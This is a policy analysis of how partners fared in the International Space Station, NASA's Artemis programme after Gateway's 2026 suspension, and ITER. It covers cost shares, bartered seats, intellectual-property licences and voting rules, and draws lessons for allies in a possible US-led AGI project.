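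### The grounded Shuttle and Japan's centrifuge

The loss of Columbia stopped construction because the remaining large modules needed the Shuttle. The Shuttle flew again in July 2005, but NASA postponed further launches until at least May 2006 because of a problem on that mission. In the meantime, American astronauts depended on Russia to reach the Station, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Space Stations* (2006). Europe and Japan had to wait for NASA because they had designed their laboratories to travel in the Shuttle's cargo bay.

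In January 2004 President Bush made the Moon and Mars NASA's new goals. He directed NASA to finish assembling the Station by the end of the decade and then retire the Shuttle. Sanchez and Voss (2015) note in *From ISS to the Moon, Mars and Beyond* that the policy included meeting America's "international obligations". Those obligations now had to compete for a limited number of flights.

One loss was the centrifuge that scientists had demanded in 1991 and that Japan was building in exchange for Kibo's launch. It had survived the cuts of 2001, when NASA expected to launch it no earlier than 2007. But in 2005, while Japan was still preparing to send it to Florida, NASA cancelled the module that was to house it.

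Japan still got the launch it had been working to earn, and shuttle crews delivered Kibo in three flights in 2008 and 2009. But the Japanese government had paid for years of work on a facility that never flew. Canada also lost its small share of the module's research space, and scientists in every partner country lost an important instrument.

Japan did better here than the partners had over the habitation module. This was probably because launching Kibo needed places on flights NASA was already preparing, whereas the habitation module and rescue vehicle needed new money from Congress.

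Europe responded to the delays by spending more cautiously. In December 2005, ESA's ministers approved only €635 million of the €970 million requested for the Station, to be released in small steps depending on the progress of the Shuttle and the ATV, according to SpaceNews. ESA decided to launch one ATV, see how it performed and wait for the Shuttle to return before ordering the next, rather than order a whole series. This limited what Europe could lose if NASA changed its plans again, but it made the supply of cargo ships less certain.

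### Who sets the retirement date

The treaty sets no date for closing the Station. Ferrazzani and Farand recall that the negotiators assumed a life of 30 years for the 1988 agreement and 10 to 15 years for its successor, but neither figure became a guaranteed minimum.

Smith describes how NASA changed its plans for how long to operate the Station. In 1993 it intended to run the Station for ten years after completing it in 2002, and perhaps for another five if the research was worthwhile. When construction fell behind, NASA kept 2012 as the end of guaranteed operations, so the partners lost a year of guaranteed use for every year of delay. By 2000 it was again promising at least ten years after completion. If the Station had closed in 2012, Europe would have had less than five years with its Columbus laboratory.

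After the 2004 policy, NASA planned to retire the Station around 2016. In 2010 the United States moved the date to 2020, in 2014 to 2024, and at the end of 2021 to 2030. Columbus may therefore be in use for almost 23 years. These changes of plan gave the partners far more use of their laboratories than they could have expected when the laboratories arrived. But the partners had to keep paying their share of the common costs, and a laboratory near the end of its life needs more upkeep.

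The United States could close the Station by itself. It could withdraw on a year's notice, or Congress could stop paying for the American modules, and the other partners could not easily run the Station without those modules. Extending the Station's life takes more cooperation. European governments subscribe to ESA's Station programme for limited periods, so they can refuse to pay for an extension, and Ferrazzani and Farand write that keeping the programme going takes significant effort. Usually, though, Washington has already announced a date, and Europe decides whether to follow it.

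### How much recourse did the partners have?

Legally, the partners could do very little. They could not outvote NASA, force it into arbitration or recover what they had spent. Ferrazzani and Farand wrote in 2014 that the partners had made their decisions "without a trace of dispute". Given the accusations of 2001, the partners can hardly all have been content. Probably none of them thought a formal dispute would achieve anything.

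The case for the treaty rests on what happened in Congress. Members tried 22 times to end the Station through NASA's funding bills in the decade before 2002, and three more times through other legislation. In June 1991 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that removed nearly all the Station's money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Cuts Funds for Space Station Project*. Supporters argued that Canada, Japan and Europe would never again join a major American scientific project if the United States proved unreliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Bill Puts O.C. Contracts in Jeopardy*. The full House reversed the committee. It rejected another attempt in April 1992 by 254 votes to 159, but in June 1993 the Station survived by a single vote, according to Bricks in Space, a hobby site.

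Because the margin was one vote, the partners may well have made the difference, but so may several other factors. McDonnell Douglas held Station contracts worth up to $4 billion and Rocketdyne held one worth $1.8 billion, which gave members from California and elsewhere a reason to vote for the project regardless of the treaty. Other members wanted to preserve the American lead in human spaceflight. We can't use the voting record to separate these motives, but supporters evidently thought the foreign commitments were worth mentioning. In 1995, Representative James Sensenbrenner promoted a bill to authorise $13.1 billion over seven years partly as a way to let NASA keep its promises to international partners, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service (AIP 1995).

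The partnership seems to have protected the Station's existence better than its usefulness. Congress did not cancel the Station, but often gave NASA less money than the agency requested. In the cuts of 2001, the United States kept the launches of the European and Japanese laboratories in its plan but dropped the crew quarters and lifeboat needed to make full use of them. A government that has signed a treaty will find it embarrassing to leave an ally's finished laboratory on the ground, but cutting the crew time available to work in it attracts much less attention.

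Owning their modules gave the partners only limited influence. Columbus belonged to Europe in 2001, but Europe could not use it without an American launch. The partners had more influence when NASA needed something they had not yet delivered. In July 2002, for example, ESA was able to win relief from its freezer obligations because it was still building the connecting modules that NASA wanted changed. It received no such compensation for the research time it would lose because of the smaller crew.

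ESA used its future operating budget to put pressure on NASA because the partners could not threaten to take back the $8.2 billion they had already spent, although that spending did give the United States a reason not to abandon them. An ally that paid for its share of an AGI project at the start would be in much the same position. An ally that supplied chips or electricity year by year could threaten to stop, which would put pressure on the United States if it still needed them and could not quickly buy them elsewhere.

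## What happened to partners who traded hardware for seats to the Moon?

Several of the agencies that built the Station later agreed to supply parts for NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon's surface, in exchange for places on its missions. Many of those parts were for Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in lunar orbit. Crews would have stayed there for up to about three months and changed spacecraft there on the way to the surface. NASA suspended Gateway on 24 March 2026, eight days before the first partner astronaut flew on an Artemis mission.

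### What each partner offered

For Artemis, Europe supplies the service module that holds propulsion and other critical systems for Orion, NASA's crew capsule. According to *NASA Convening Artemis International Partners Next Week* (2026), a SpacePolicyOnline article, the first three modules compensated NASA for Space Station operating costs, and ESA later ordered three more. Airbus builds them and had delivered four by March 2026. ESA was also building two parts of Gateway: a habitation module called I-Hab, and ESPRIT, a module for communications and refuelling with windows for the crew.

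In October 2020 NASA agreed to fly three European astronauts in return for Europe's work on Orion and Gateway, according to European Spaceflight's *Italy Skips Crew Allocation Queue Thanks to Astronaut’s Test Pilot Experience* (2026). The first three Orion service modules had already covered Station costs, so Europe was presumably earning these seats with the next three and its Gateway modules. In November 2025 ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, announced that the seats would go to a German, a French and an Italian astronaut, with the German flying first.

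Besides helping Europe with I-Hab, Japan offered a pressurised rover for the lunar surface. Astronauts can live inside it for long periods and put on spacesuits only to go outside. In exchange, the United States agreed to land two Japanese astronauts on the Moon, one of whom would be the first non-American to land under Artemis.

Canada became the first partner to join Gateway in February 2019, when it agreed to build Canadarm3, a successor to the Space Station's robotic arm. The Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen had a seat on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon without a landing or a stop at Gateway.

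The United Arab Emirates joined last, with an airlock for Gateway. NASA had once hoped that Russia would provide it.

### A number of seats instead of a share

Artemis has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Agreement that all the Station's partners signed. Each partner made its own agreement with the United States, in some cases between space agencies rather than governments. Europe's 2020 agreement, for example, is between ESA and NASA. SpaceNews' *ESA astronaut assignment on Artemis 3 part of negotiations* describes ESA's supply of service modules as barter.

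The partners also received a different kind of right. Europe holds a percentage of the Station's resources, whereas in Artemis it was to get three flights. That number can't shrink as Europe's research time did when NASA cut the Station's crew, but the flights are worth nothing if the missions don't take place. Europe's seats were on missions to Gateway, so they had no destination once NASA stopped building it.

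A treaty like the Station's might not have changed this, since it would still have let the United States cancel American hardware. But Europe has a laboratory in orbit under that treaty, and no Artemis partner had anything comparable by March 2026.

An ally in an AGI project would be safer with a right to use the most capable model the US government uses, because that right would not depend on any one part of the project.

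### The decision to suspend Gateway

The partners knew that Gateway was in danger. President Trump's budget request for 2026 proposed cancelling it, but Congress provided $2.6 billion for it. In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, announced major changes to Artemis without explaining what they meant for Gateway. On 18 March Lori Glaze, another senior NASA official, told a conference that NASA was "continuing with Gateway" and still working with its partners.

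The next day, Aschbacher told journalists that NASA would present its new plans to the partners in Washington the following week. He could not comment on the plans because he had not seen them. He promised that NASA would find "a very united Europe". Five days later, NASA announced the suspension.

Isaacman said NASA tried to follow a "no surprises" policy, but the advance conversations he described were with Congress, the White House and industry. Some people in foreign space agencies said privately that parts of the announcement had surprised them, according to The Space Review's *Igniting a new vision for NASA* (2026).

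NASA presented the change as a pause of Gateway "in its current form", and Isaacman did not rule out building a station in lunar orbit later. But the original Gateway is unlikely to return. NASA has reassigned its power and propulsion unit to a nuclear-powered spacecraft that it wants to launch to Mars in late 2028. Officials also indicated that any future station would probably look different (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

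The partners' best legal protection may have been an American budget law. Foust (2026) wrote in *NASA halts work on Gateway to develop a lunar base* that the shift to a lunar base would need approval from Congress, because the law that provided the $2.6 billion defined Gateway as an "outpost in orbit around the Moon". But only Congress could enforce that condition, and Congress could also remove it. In November, NASA was awarding new contracts for the lunar base.

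Isaacman justified the change by saying that the United States was in a race with China to land the next people on the Moon, and that months would decide it. Carlos Garcia-Galan, a former Gateway manager who now runs the Moon base programme, said that NASA did not need Gateway for its main objectives. NASA plans instead to spend $20 billion over seven years on a base at the lunar south pole. The Canadian news site SpaceQ adds that Gateway's first operations were already slipping into the 2030s.

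There is also a technical argument for leaving Gateway out. Under the earlier plan, SpaceX's Starship lander would have waited for the crew in a distant lunar orbit. In the revised plan, Starship docks with Orion in Earth orbit and carries it to a low orbit around the Moon. The Space Review's *Artemis 3 take shape* (2026) explains that without the wait, Starship would need less propellant and so fewer refuelling launches. Crews would also have more ways to abort a landing. NASA had reasons to drop Gateway that had nothing to do with its partners, so they could not have prevented the decision simply by delivering their hardware on time.

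### Who paid for the unused hardware

As of March 2026, NASA's own habitation module for Gateway, HALO, had just arrived in the United States from Italy for final outfitting. I-Hab was under construction in Italy, and Canadarm3 was still in design.

NASA lost money too. Its inspector general found that contracts for since-cancelled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion after huge cost increases and delays (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). That figure excludes the partners' own spending. Canada's stake in Gateway and Canadarm3 is $1.68 billion, presumably in Canadian dollars (Boucher, 2026, *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future*).

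In-kind contributions make it easier for a lead state to change its plans, because each partner pays its own suppliers. MDA Space (2026), the company developing Canadarm3, reminded investors on the day of the announcement that its contract was with the Canadian Space Agency, not NASA, and was unchanged. This left the Canadian government with a contract for an arm that had no station to work on, and NASA had no contract with MDA to cancel.

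### What became of the seats

**Europe** had to renegotiate its seats. On 1 April Aschbacher told AFP that he would negotiate with Isaacman over using Europe's Gateway seats for flights to the lunar surface. He did not know how many seats Europe would get or what "countervalue" it would have to offer. Europe had expected to earn its seats with hardware it was already building, and NASA could now ask for more. This is a mild form of hold-up, because Europe's spending on I-Hab was worth much less to it without NASA's cooperation.

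In June, NASA named the Italian ESA astronaut Luca Parmitano as the pilot of Artemis III. Aschbacher called the assignment a "first step" in the negotiations and said it had not been at all clear a couple of weeks earlier. But Artemis III is no longer going to the Moon. NASA has turned it into a test flight in low Earth orbit, planned for mid-2027, in which Orion will try to dock with prototypes of two lunar landers.

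It isn't clear whether this flight counts as one of the three NASA promised. European Spaceflight describes it as ESA's first Artemis crew slot, while Aschbacher treats the November 2025 plan as out of date. If it does count, Europe has traded a trip to lunar orbit for one to Earth orbit, where its astronauts already fly on the Station. Germany is also no longer first in line. ESA said the new mission needed a test pilot, and Parmitano is one.

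**Italy** did much better by negotiating for itself. It belongs to ESA, but its own space agency had hired Thales Alenia Space to develop the Multi-Purpose Habitat, a living module for the lunar surface. A week after NASA suspended Gateway, an Italian minister and Isaacman signed an agreement in Washington that made the habitat part of Artemis and promised to put an Italian on the Moon, as ANSA's *An Italian astronaut will walk on the Moon says ASI* reported.

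Italy now expects two of its astronauts to land on the Moon. In September, Isaacman said that Italy was committing more than $5 billion to the habitat and called this a "good deal" (Parsonson, 2026, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*). That is more than $2.5 billion per astronaut, although Italy also gets the industrial work and a role in the base.

Il Sole 24 Ore quotes a comparison between the document that Italy and NASA signed and their 1997 memorandum, under which Italian industry built about half of the Station's living modules. Parsonson calls the new document a statement of intent, which normally records a political commitment and creates no legal duty. So whether Italy's seats are safer than Europe's were depends less on the document than on whether NASA continues to want the habitat.

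**Japan** kept its place in the plan. NASA named the Japanese rover as a major contribution to the second phase of its base. After the suspension, AFP reported that a Japanese astronaut was still due to travel before the first European. Japan's work on I-Hab is as uncertain as Europe's, but the United States had promised the landings in exchange for the rover.

**Canada** got its flight before it delivered its hardware. Its astronaut, Hansen, left for the Moon on 1 April, when the Canadian arm was still in design, so NASA could no longer take the flight back by changing the programme.

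Canada still has to find a use for its robotic arm, Canadarm3. On 6 August it announced that it would adapt the technology for work on the lunar surface, such as moving cargo and inspecting sites. The Canadian Space Agency's statement, *Canada intends to repurpose Canadarm3 investments to support the next phase* (2026), also suggests that Canadian companies could sell versions of it for new stations in Earth orbit. The value of MDA's contract, about C$1 billion, did not change, according to the Russian article *Роботизированная рука Canadarm3 не полетит на окололунную станцию Gateway* (2026). But on 10 November Boucher reported that Canada was still reviewing what to do with its investment. NASA's plans for the base include a separate Canadian vehicle for carrying loads, so Canada will probably have some role there even if the arm isn't used.

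**The United Arab Emirates** responded most warmly. Its space centre said its partnership with NASA and engagement with Artemis would continue. It did not mention the airlock in the statement quoted in The Space Review.

### Which contributions kept their value

| Contribution | Partner | Intended for | After the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion service modules | Europe | Every Orion flight | NASA has asked for more |
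| Pressurised rover | Japan | Lunar surface | In the plan for the base from about 2029 |
| Multi-Purpose Habitat | Italy | Lunar surface | In the plan for the base from about 2032, perhaps earlier |
| I-Hab and ESPRIT | Europe, with Japan on I-Hab | Gateway | ESA is studying how to reuse the living quarters |
| Canadarm3 | Canada | Gateway | Canada intends to adapt the technology |
| Airlock | United Arab Emirates | Gateway | Uncertain |

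The partners who had invested in hardware for the lunar surface kept or improved their seats. This was partly luck, since Japan and Italy could not have known when they began that NASA would abandon Gateway. Japan had also spread its risk by working on both Gateway and surface hardware. A partner with only one contribution, such as the Emirates, had no other hardware to trade for a seat.

The stage of the work also mattered, and in this case a partner that had kept to its schedule was worse off than one that had barely started. MDA could offer to redesign Canadarm3 for the lunar surface because it had not yet built the arm. I-Hab was already under construction for an orbiting station and would need changes before anyone could live in it on the Moon.

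NASA needs a new service module for every Orion flight, so Europe can ask for something in return each time, whereas Canada would hand over its arm only once. In June, Aschbacher said that NASA was asking for more modules and that ESA was discussing a seventh and an eighth with industry. By November, ESA was looking to place additional orders, according to Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases*.

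By early December, however, Europe had not secured a landing in return for the modules. They may have helped it get the seat on Artemis III, as Aschbacher's account suggests. Defending the all-male crew, Isaacman said that NASA's Astronaut Office chose the people who gave the mission the best chance of success and that political appointees were not involved. Both accounts could be true if NASA first decided to give ESA a seat and the Astronaut Office then chose who would fill it.

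Europe's bargaining position could also weaken. In its 2026 budget, the White House proposed ending Orion and its rocket after Artemis III. Congress funded two more missions, but NASA wants to buy more of its lunar transport commercially after Artemis V. If NASA stopped flying Orion then, it would not need even the sixth module, which Europe has already ordered. If NASA bought Orion flights as a service, ESA might have to deal with the capsule's American manufacturer instead of bartering with NASA.

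Italy's success shows another weakness in Europe's position, which is that its countries can make separate deals. Twelve days after Aschbacher promised a united Europe, Italy, an ESA member, had signed its own agreement with NASA. Italy broke no promise, and its habitat was already a national project. But NASA got a $5 billion habitat from one European country before settling what it owed the others. The US could also deal separately with allies negotiating over an AGI project. If the Netherlands could get good terms alone in exchange for its chipmaking machines, it would have little reason to insist on better terms for Europe as a whole.

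### Could the partners gain from the change?

The new plan could give the partners something better than they lost. Aschbacher wants Europeans to walk on the Moon, and a seat to Gateway would have taken them only into orbit around it. NASA hopes to land a crew every six months once the base is under way. Two crewed missions a year from 2029 to 2031 would make six flights, which would leave room for seats beyond those Japan and Italy expect. NASA has also asked for further contributions of living quarters, vehicles and logistics, so partners have more to offer than they did for one small station.

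Aschbacher has mentioned several things Europe could trade besides service modules, including rovers, robots, a lunar communications and navigation network called Moonlight, and the return of cargo to Earth. ESA is also developing a cargo lander that will deliver up to 1,500 kilograms to the lunar surface from the 2030s, according to ESA's *Argonaut*. In June, Aschbacher told TVP World that the talks looked "very, very promising".

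The Argonaut lander may earn Europe less than it hopes, because NASA will have other ways to deliver cargo. In November NASA chose eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of lunar deliveries over ten years. Argonaut would still give Europe its own way to send equipment to the Moon, but NASA needs it less than it needs the service module.

All of this assumes NASA keeps to its timetable. It hopes to make the first landing in 2028, but its inspector general warned in April that the lunar spacesuit might not be ready until after 2030. In May a New Glenn rocket exploded on its launch pad. Blue Origin needs both the rocket and the pad to launch one of the two landers, and many people in the industry expect pad repairs to take at least a year.

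The plan could also change again. President Obama dropped Bush's goal of returning to the Moon in favour of Mars, and Trump restored it in 2017. Japan's rover and Italy's habitat depend on the base as much as I-Hab depended on Gateway, and NASA does not expect to need the habitat until after at least one more presidential election.

### Europe's attempt to depend less on NASA

ESA has responded by looking for alternatives. In June, Aschbacher asked whether Europe was a pilot or "merely passengers" (Jones, 2026, *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*). In September, ESA (2026) signed a contract worth up to €760 million with The Exploration Company for a capsule that will carry cargo to and from the Station. It covers a €310 million demonstration flight and two optional missions. ESA presents this as a step towards autonomy, but it also intends to use its cargo return programme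 to pay NASA for Station costs.

Carrying people would cost far more. ESA's preliminary estimate for a European crew vehicle is about €9 billion up to 2036, according to Infobae's *La ESA deberá seguir colaborando con la NASA para pisar la Luna* (2026). That is more than ESA's old estimate for Europe's whole share of the Station. The vehicle would reach only low Earth orbit, so Europeans would still need NASA to land on the Moon.

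ESA will ask its member states to take a much smaller step when their ministers meet in Rome on 15 December. It wants to redirect €260 million to early studies of the crew vehicle, robotic lunar missions, new uses for Gateway's living quarters and further work on service modules. Some of the money comes from activities that NASA stopped, so Europe had not spent its whole Gateway budget when the plan changed. Its governments will not decide whether to go further until 2028. Until then, ESA has to negotiate with NASA without a crew vehicle of its own or a firm plan to build one.

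## Why does ITER give every member the results, whatever it paid?

Europe has to bargain with NASA for every seat to the Moon, but its position in ITER is much safer because it hosts the reactor and pays for almost half of it. But it has no greater right to ITER's technology than India or South Korea, which each pay about a fifth as much.

The members could accept this partly because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. Europe and Japan can both use the same magnet design, whereas they can't both use the same hour of an astronaut's time on the space station. Europe also gets other things for its money, above all the reactor site and the work that comes with it. And the members give up less than it seems, because the free licence covers only publicly funded fusion research, and a company that wants to sell fusion power may have to pay.

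### Who pays, and in what

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), which includes the negotiators' final papers, puts Europe's share of the construction cost at 45.46% and each other member's at 9.09%. The negotiators had agreed that the host would pay 50% and everyone else 10%, but with seven members that comes to 110%, so they divided the estimated cost into eleven parts, of which Europe pays five and the others one each. The extra 10% became a reserve that the members pay only if the ITER Council unanimously agrees. The shares are still about the same, as mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026) gives 45.6% for Europe and 9.1% for Russia, still a member. Once the reactor is running, Europe will pay 34% of the costs, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four 10% each.

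Members supply more than 80% of the construction resources in kind. To compare a Russian magnet with a Japanese one, the negotiators split the machine into about 90 packages and valued each in ITER's own unit of account. A thousand units equal $1 million at January 1989 prices, and construction came to about 3.58 million units.

The United States, for example, agreed to make all of the central solenoid, the tall magnet in the middle of the machine, from superconducting cable supplied by Japan. The solenoid counts for 39,600 units, so delivering it covers about 12% of the American share of construction, even if the work costs far more than expected. This keeps wages and exchange rates out of the accounts, but it leaves each government to pay for its own suppliers' overruns. If ITER changes the design, the draft financial rules of 2006 let a member ask the Council for relief once the extra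 cost passes a threshold.

For each component, ITER and the member's domestic agency sign a procurement arrangement that sets the specification, schedule and value. The agency then chooses and pays a supplier, while ITER monitors the work. Ownership normally passes to ITER when it accepts the component, so Europe doesn't own the vacuum vessel sectors it supplies as it owns Columbus.

An agency that has trouble supplying a component must agree on a recovery plan with ITER's Director-General. If they can't agree, the agency must give ITER enough money to buy the component and cover the administrative cost of taking over the job. This is stricter than the Station's rule, which requires only a meeting, but ITER cannot force a government to pay.

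### What members may use, and for what

ITER members' rights to its technology depend on how the technology was developed and what they want to do with it, so the common shorthand "full access" overstates them. The agreement's annex on intellectual property, in the Official Journal of the European Union, separates generated intellectual property, which members or ITER produce in carrying out the agreement, from background intellectual property, which was developed before the agreement or outside it.

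| Technology from a member or its supplier | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free licence that the owner can't revoke | Licence on terms no worse than other customers get | Owner encouraged to make deals |
| Background, not secret | Free licence that the owner can't revoke, if ITER needs the technology | Best efforts to supply the component or license the technology | Owner encouraged to license it |
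| Background, secret | Best efforts to sell a licence or the component | Best efforts to supply the component or license the technology | Owner encouraged to license it |

The owner keeps title in every case. ITER owns what its staff invent. Its free licence to members is slightly wider because it also covers fusion research that no government sponsors.

Experimental results are easier to get. ITER must publish its scientific findings or make them widely available after allowing time to protect inventions, so even countries that paid nothing will be able to read them. Members will also have remote access to the data and can send visiting scientists. But the negotiators agreed that each member should be able to take part in operations in line with its relative contribution, so Europe could expect a larger role in the experiments than India, although both have the same right to the data.

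National export controls override all these rights. The agreement does not require a member to transfer equipment or technology if that member's laws forbid it. The same exception in an AGI agreement would give allies little assurance of access, because the United States could extend its export controls to the model weights it had promised to share.

The treatment of trade secrets would cause even more trouble. A US-led AGI project would probably start from American companies' existing models and training methods, most of which are kept secret. Under ITER's terms, those would be secret background technology. An ally might get a free licence to everything the project invented and still have to buy access to the models it started from.

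### From a Korean factory to a German laboratory

Suppose a South Korean company making vessel sectors finds a way to weld thick steel with less distortion. Korea should already have identified any technology the company brought to the job. ITER asks its own contractors to declare such technology in writing, according to the ITER Organization's *Intellectual property* page.

Korean law and the company's contract determine whether the company or the government owns the new method. If the government owns it, Korea must give the other members the details. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a central database where domestic agencies and contractors declare their inventions, so that other agencies can find them and ask for a licence.

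A public laboratory in Germany now wants to use the method in an experimental reactor. Europe can get a free licence from Korea and pass it on to the laboratory, and Korea can't cancel it later. If a German company wants to use the method in a commercial fusion plant, Korea must offer a licence but may charge for it. The price and other terms can't be worse than those Korea offers elsewhere, and Korea can revoke the licence only if the German side breaks the contract. A German shipyard would have no right to the method and would have to negotiate with the owner.

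A laboratory in Canada would be worse off than one in Germany. Canada withdrew from the negotiations in December 2003, so it has no licence to pass on. Korea could license the method to Canadians only under rules that the Council had adopted unanimously.

The method might also require welding data that the company collected years before and has kept secret. ITER could use the data free of charge to build and repair its own reactor. The German laboratory would have to pay for the data, and Korea would only have to use its best efforts to arrange a sale.

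All of this depends on governments imposing the same terms on their suppliers. The US Department of Energy did so by attaching the *Annex of Information and Intellectual Property* to its contract for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

### Why six members make the same cable

A licence for the welding method would not give the Germans the skill to use it. The annex covers know-how only if someone has documented it, and much of what factory workers learn is never written down. For example, an experienced crew may know how to correct a weld when the steel starts to warp but be unable to explain it fully in a manual.

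The members seem to have wanted this kind of experience for their own industries. The 2006 plan splits the superconducting cable for ITER's largest set of magnets among six of the seven members. Japan makes 25% of it, Europe, Russia and South Korea 20% each, the United States 8% and China 7%. Europe and Japan both make the windings for these magnets.

Buying from one or two suppliers would have been simpler. The negotiators wrote that they wanted to reduce risk and had considered each member's "capabilities and priorities". Reducing risk could explain a second or third supplier, but hardly a sixth. The more likely reason is that a country hoping to build fusion power plants wants companies that have already made the difficult parts. The members were willing to pay for this, adjusting the construction estimate for split orders and including 2,500 units to verify manufacture in the Japanese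 half of the winding work.

Skill can still pass from one member to another if they work together. The 2006 plan gave Europe 80% of the main vessel and South Korea 20%, but Korea ended up making four of the nine sectors. The European sectors took 16 years and more than two million hours of work, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). Marc Lachaise, who runs Europe's domestic agency, said the agency had applied lessons from its Korean counterpart to the remaining sectors.

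An ally in an AGI project would have the same problem if it received the model weights and training code but had never trained a large model. It could run the system but might struggle to build the next one if the United States stopped sharing. Sending its own engineers to work on the training would help more than a broader licence.

### Votes, disputes and leaving

ITER's members have equal rights to technology but not equal votes on everything. The Council must be unanimous on the total budget, the division of costs, the Director-General's appointment and the admission of new members, so each member has a veto over all of these. On most other questions, such as the annual budget, the members must try to reach consensus before holding a vote, in which their votes reflect their contributions.

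Under the draft voting rules of 2006, Europe has three votes during construction and each other member has one. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so Europe can block a proposal with one ally, but the other six members can outvote it if they all agree. Europe can lose a vote on the annual budget this way even though it pays 45%, but that budget must fit within a total that Europe can veto. When operation begins, Europe is to have six votes out of 20, Japan and the United States three each, and the others two each. A decision will then need 11 votes from at least four members.

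The Council can extend the ITER agreement only by a unanimous vote, which it must hold by 2036, so any member could demand something in return for its consent. The agreement took effect in 2007 and lasts 35 years, with the last five normally set aside for shutting the reactor down. Without an extension, experiments would end in about 2037, two years before ITER plans to start using deuterium and tritium. The Council can add up to ten years if it votes at least six years before the agreement expires. Even with the full extension, ITER would have about eight years of experiments with this fuel, unless the members amended the treaty or agreed on a shorter shutdown. The negotiators had planned on 20 years of operation.

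Any state or international organisation may apply to join ITER, and the Council sets the terms. India joined the negotiations in December 2005, after the others had settled on a site, and received the same construction share and rights to technology as the rest. A similar rule could let an AGI project admit allies later, but it could let a single early member keep them out.

ITER's members have slightly more recourse in a dispute than the Station's partners do. If talks fail, either side can ask the Council's chair to mediate. The chair must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish the mediation within another 60 and write a report recommending a solution. Nobody has to accept the recommendation, and arbitration requires both sides' consent, so a member that expects to lose can refuse it, as a Station partner can.

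Leaving ITER is much harder than leaving the Station. No member could withdraw in the first ten years, and Europe, as host, can't withdraw at all. A member that gave notice in March 2027 would leave at the end of 2028 but would still owe its full contribution to construction. If it left after the reactor had started operating, it would also owe its share of decommissioning. The departing member would keep the licences it already had, and the other members would keep their licences to its technology.

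An ally in an AGI project should want the same protection for its licences. A right to keep using a model after leaving would be worth more if the ally already had a copy of the weights, because the United States could cut off access to a model running in an American data centre regardless of the licence.

### What Japan got for losing the reactor

By December 2003, negotiations over where to build ITER had reached a stand-off between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The members chose Cadarache in June 2005, after Europe and Japan had agreed on what the losing side would receive.

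Europe and Japan agreed to contribute €339 million each to joint fusion projects in Japan. Europe also promised to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. The concession most valuable to Japanese industry was that Europe let Japan supply some of the components Europe had undertaken to provide, worth about 10% of the construction cost. Japan therefore makes roughly twice as much of the hardware as China, India or the United States, for the same 9.09% share of the cost.

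The joint projects included JT-60SA, a tokamak in Japan that Europe and Japan financed together. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) calls it the largest fusion device in operation. According to OKDIARIO's *The world’s largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning*, it first produced plasma at low power in late 2023, then shut down for an upgrade, and should begin a new six-month campaign at the end of 2026. By the time ITER starts, Japan will therefore have had a working machine at home for more than a decade.

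Japan got these terms because the others needed its consent to the site. It also took most of its compensation in forms that ITER's later delays could not easily reduce, such as factory orders and a reactor on its own territory. An ally that agreed to let the United States host all of an AGI project's computing could ask for similar compensation, such as control of a smaller data centre at home.

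### Did equal access make members less willing to pay?

The United States has been the least steady of the major contributors. It helped design ITER in the 1990s but left at the end of the decade after Congress ended its funding. It was absent when talks on building the reactor began in November 2001, and rejoined in February 2003. Congress cut nearly all of ITER's money from the 2008 budget, months after the agreement took effect. The United States later fell behind on its cash contributions but kept paying American suppliers for components.

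The US commitment to fusion is still uncertain. *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut fusion funding by about $40 million, though that figure covers fusion research as a whole, not ITER alone.

The ban on early withdrawal did not prevent the 2008 cut, because a government can stop paying without leaving. Unlike the Station's treaty, the ITER agreement does not excuse missed payments when funds are short, but it also doesn't let the Council suspend a late payer's licences or votes.

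Giving every member the results, whatever it paid, gives members a reason to pay less. Suppose one member withholds €70 million, and the resulting delay reduces the value of the research by €70 million, a loss the seven members share equally. That member saves €70 million and bears only €10 million of the loss. It would lose more if its access to the technology depended on its payments.

Contributing in kind reduces the temptation to underpay. When Congress pays for the central solenoid, American companies get most of the money and the experience of building it, whereas cash goes into a common budget in France. It makes sense, then, that the United States protected its hardware orders and let its cash payments slip. An AGI project that relied on allies' cash would probably have the same trouble getting paid, whereas a contribution of chips or electricity would have supporters at home.

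Annual budgets and changes of government seem to explain the American lapses better than equal access does. Congress repeatedly cut the Station's budget even though the United States keeps more than three-quarters of the Station's shared power and crew time. The United States also first left ITER years before the members wrote the present rules.

Long delays have also weakened the incentive. In July 2024 ITER moved its first plasma from 2025 to at least 2033. Sözcü puts the total delay against the original schedule at about 18 years. A late component from one member can hold up the others, who cannot claim compensation for the research they have missed.

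Private companies have begun to compete with ITER. Using figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency, Techniques de l'Ingénieur counts 66 private fusion projects worldwide, 35 of them in the United States. These companies own what they invent outside ITER, and the other members have no claim to it unless it goes into an ITER component. If a private company builds a working power plant first, every member will still have its equal licence to ITER's technology, but the licence will be worth much less. An AGI project would face the same risk on a shorter timescale, since an outside company could overtake it within months.

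ITER's members could have given each other more reason to pay without giving up equal access. For example, they could have withheld licences to new inventions from any member in arrears and restored them once it paid. That would be easier to enforce in an AGI project, where the operator could limit a late payer's use of the newest model. But if the United States ran the project, it could switch off its allies' access when they fell behind on payments, and they would have no similar way to penalise the United States.

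## How did both partnerships survive Russia's invasion of Ukraine?

The United States strained both partnerships by cutting budgets and changing plans. Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 strained them differently, because most of the other partners imposed sanctions on Russia. Russians and Americans still share the Station, and Russian components still go into ITER. But Europe ended a joint Mars mission with Russia within five months, and CERN let its agreement with Russia expire.

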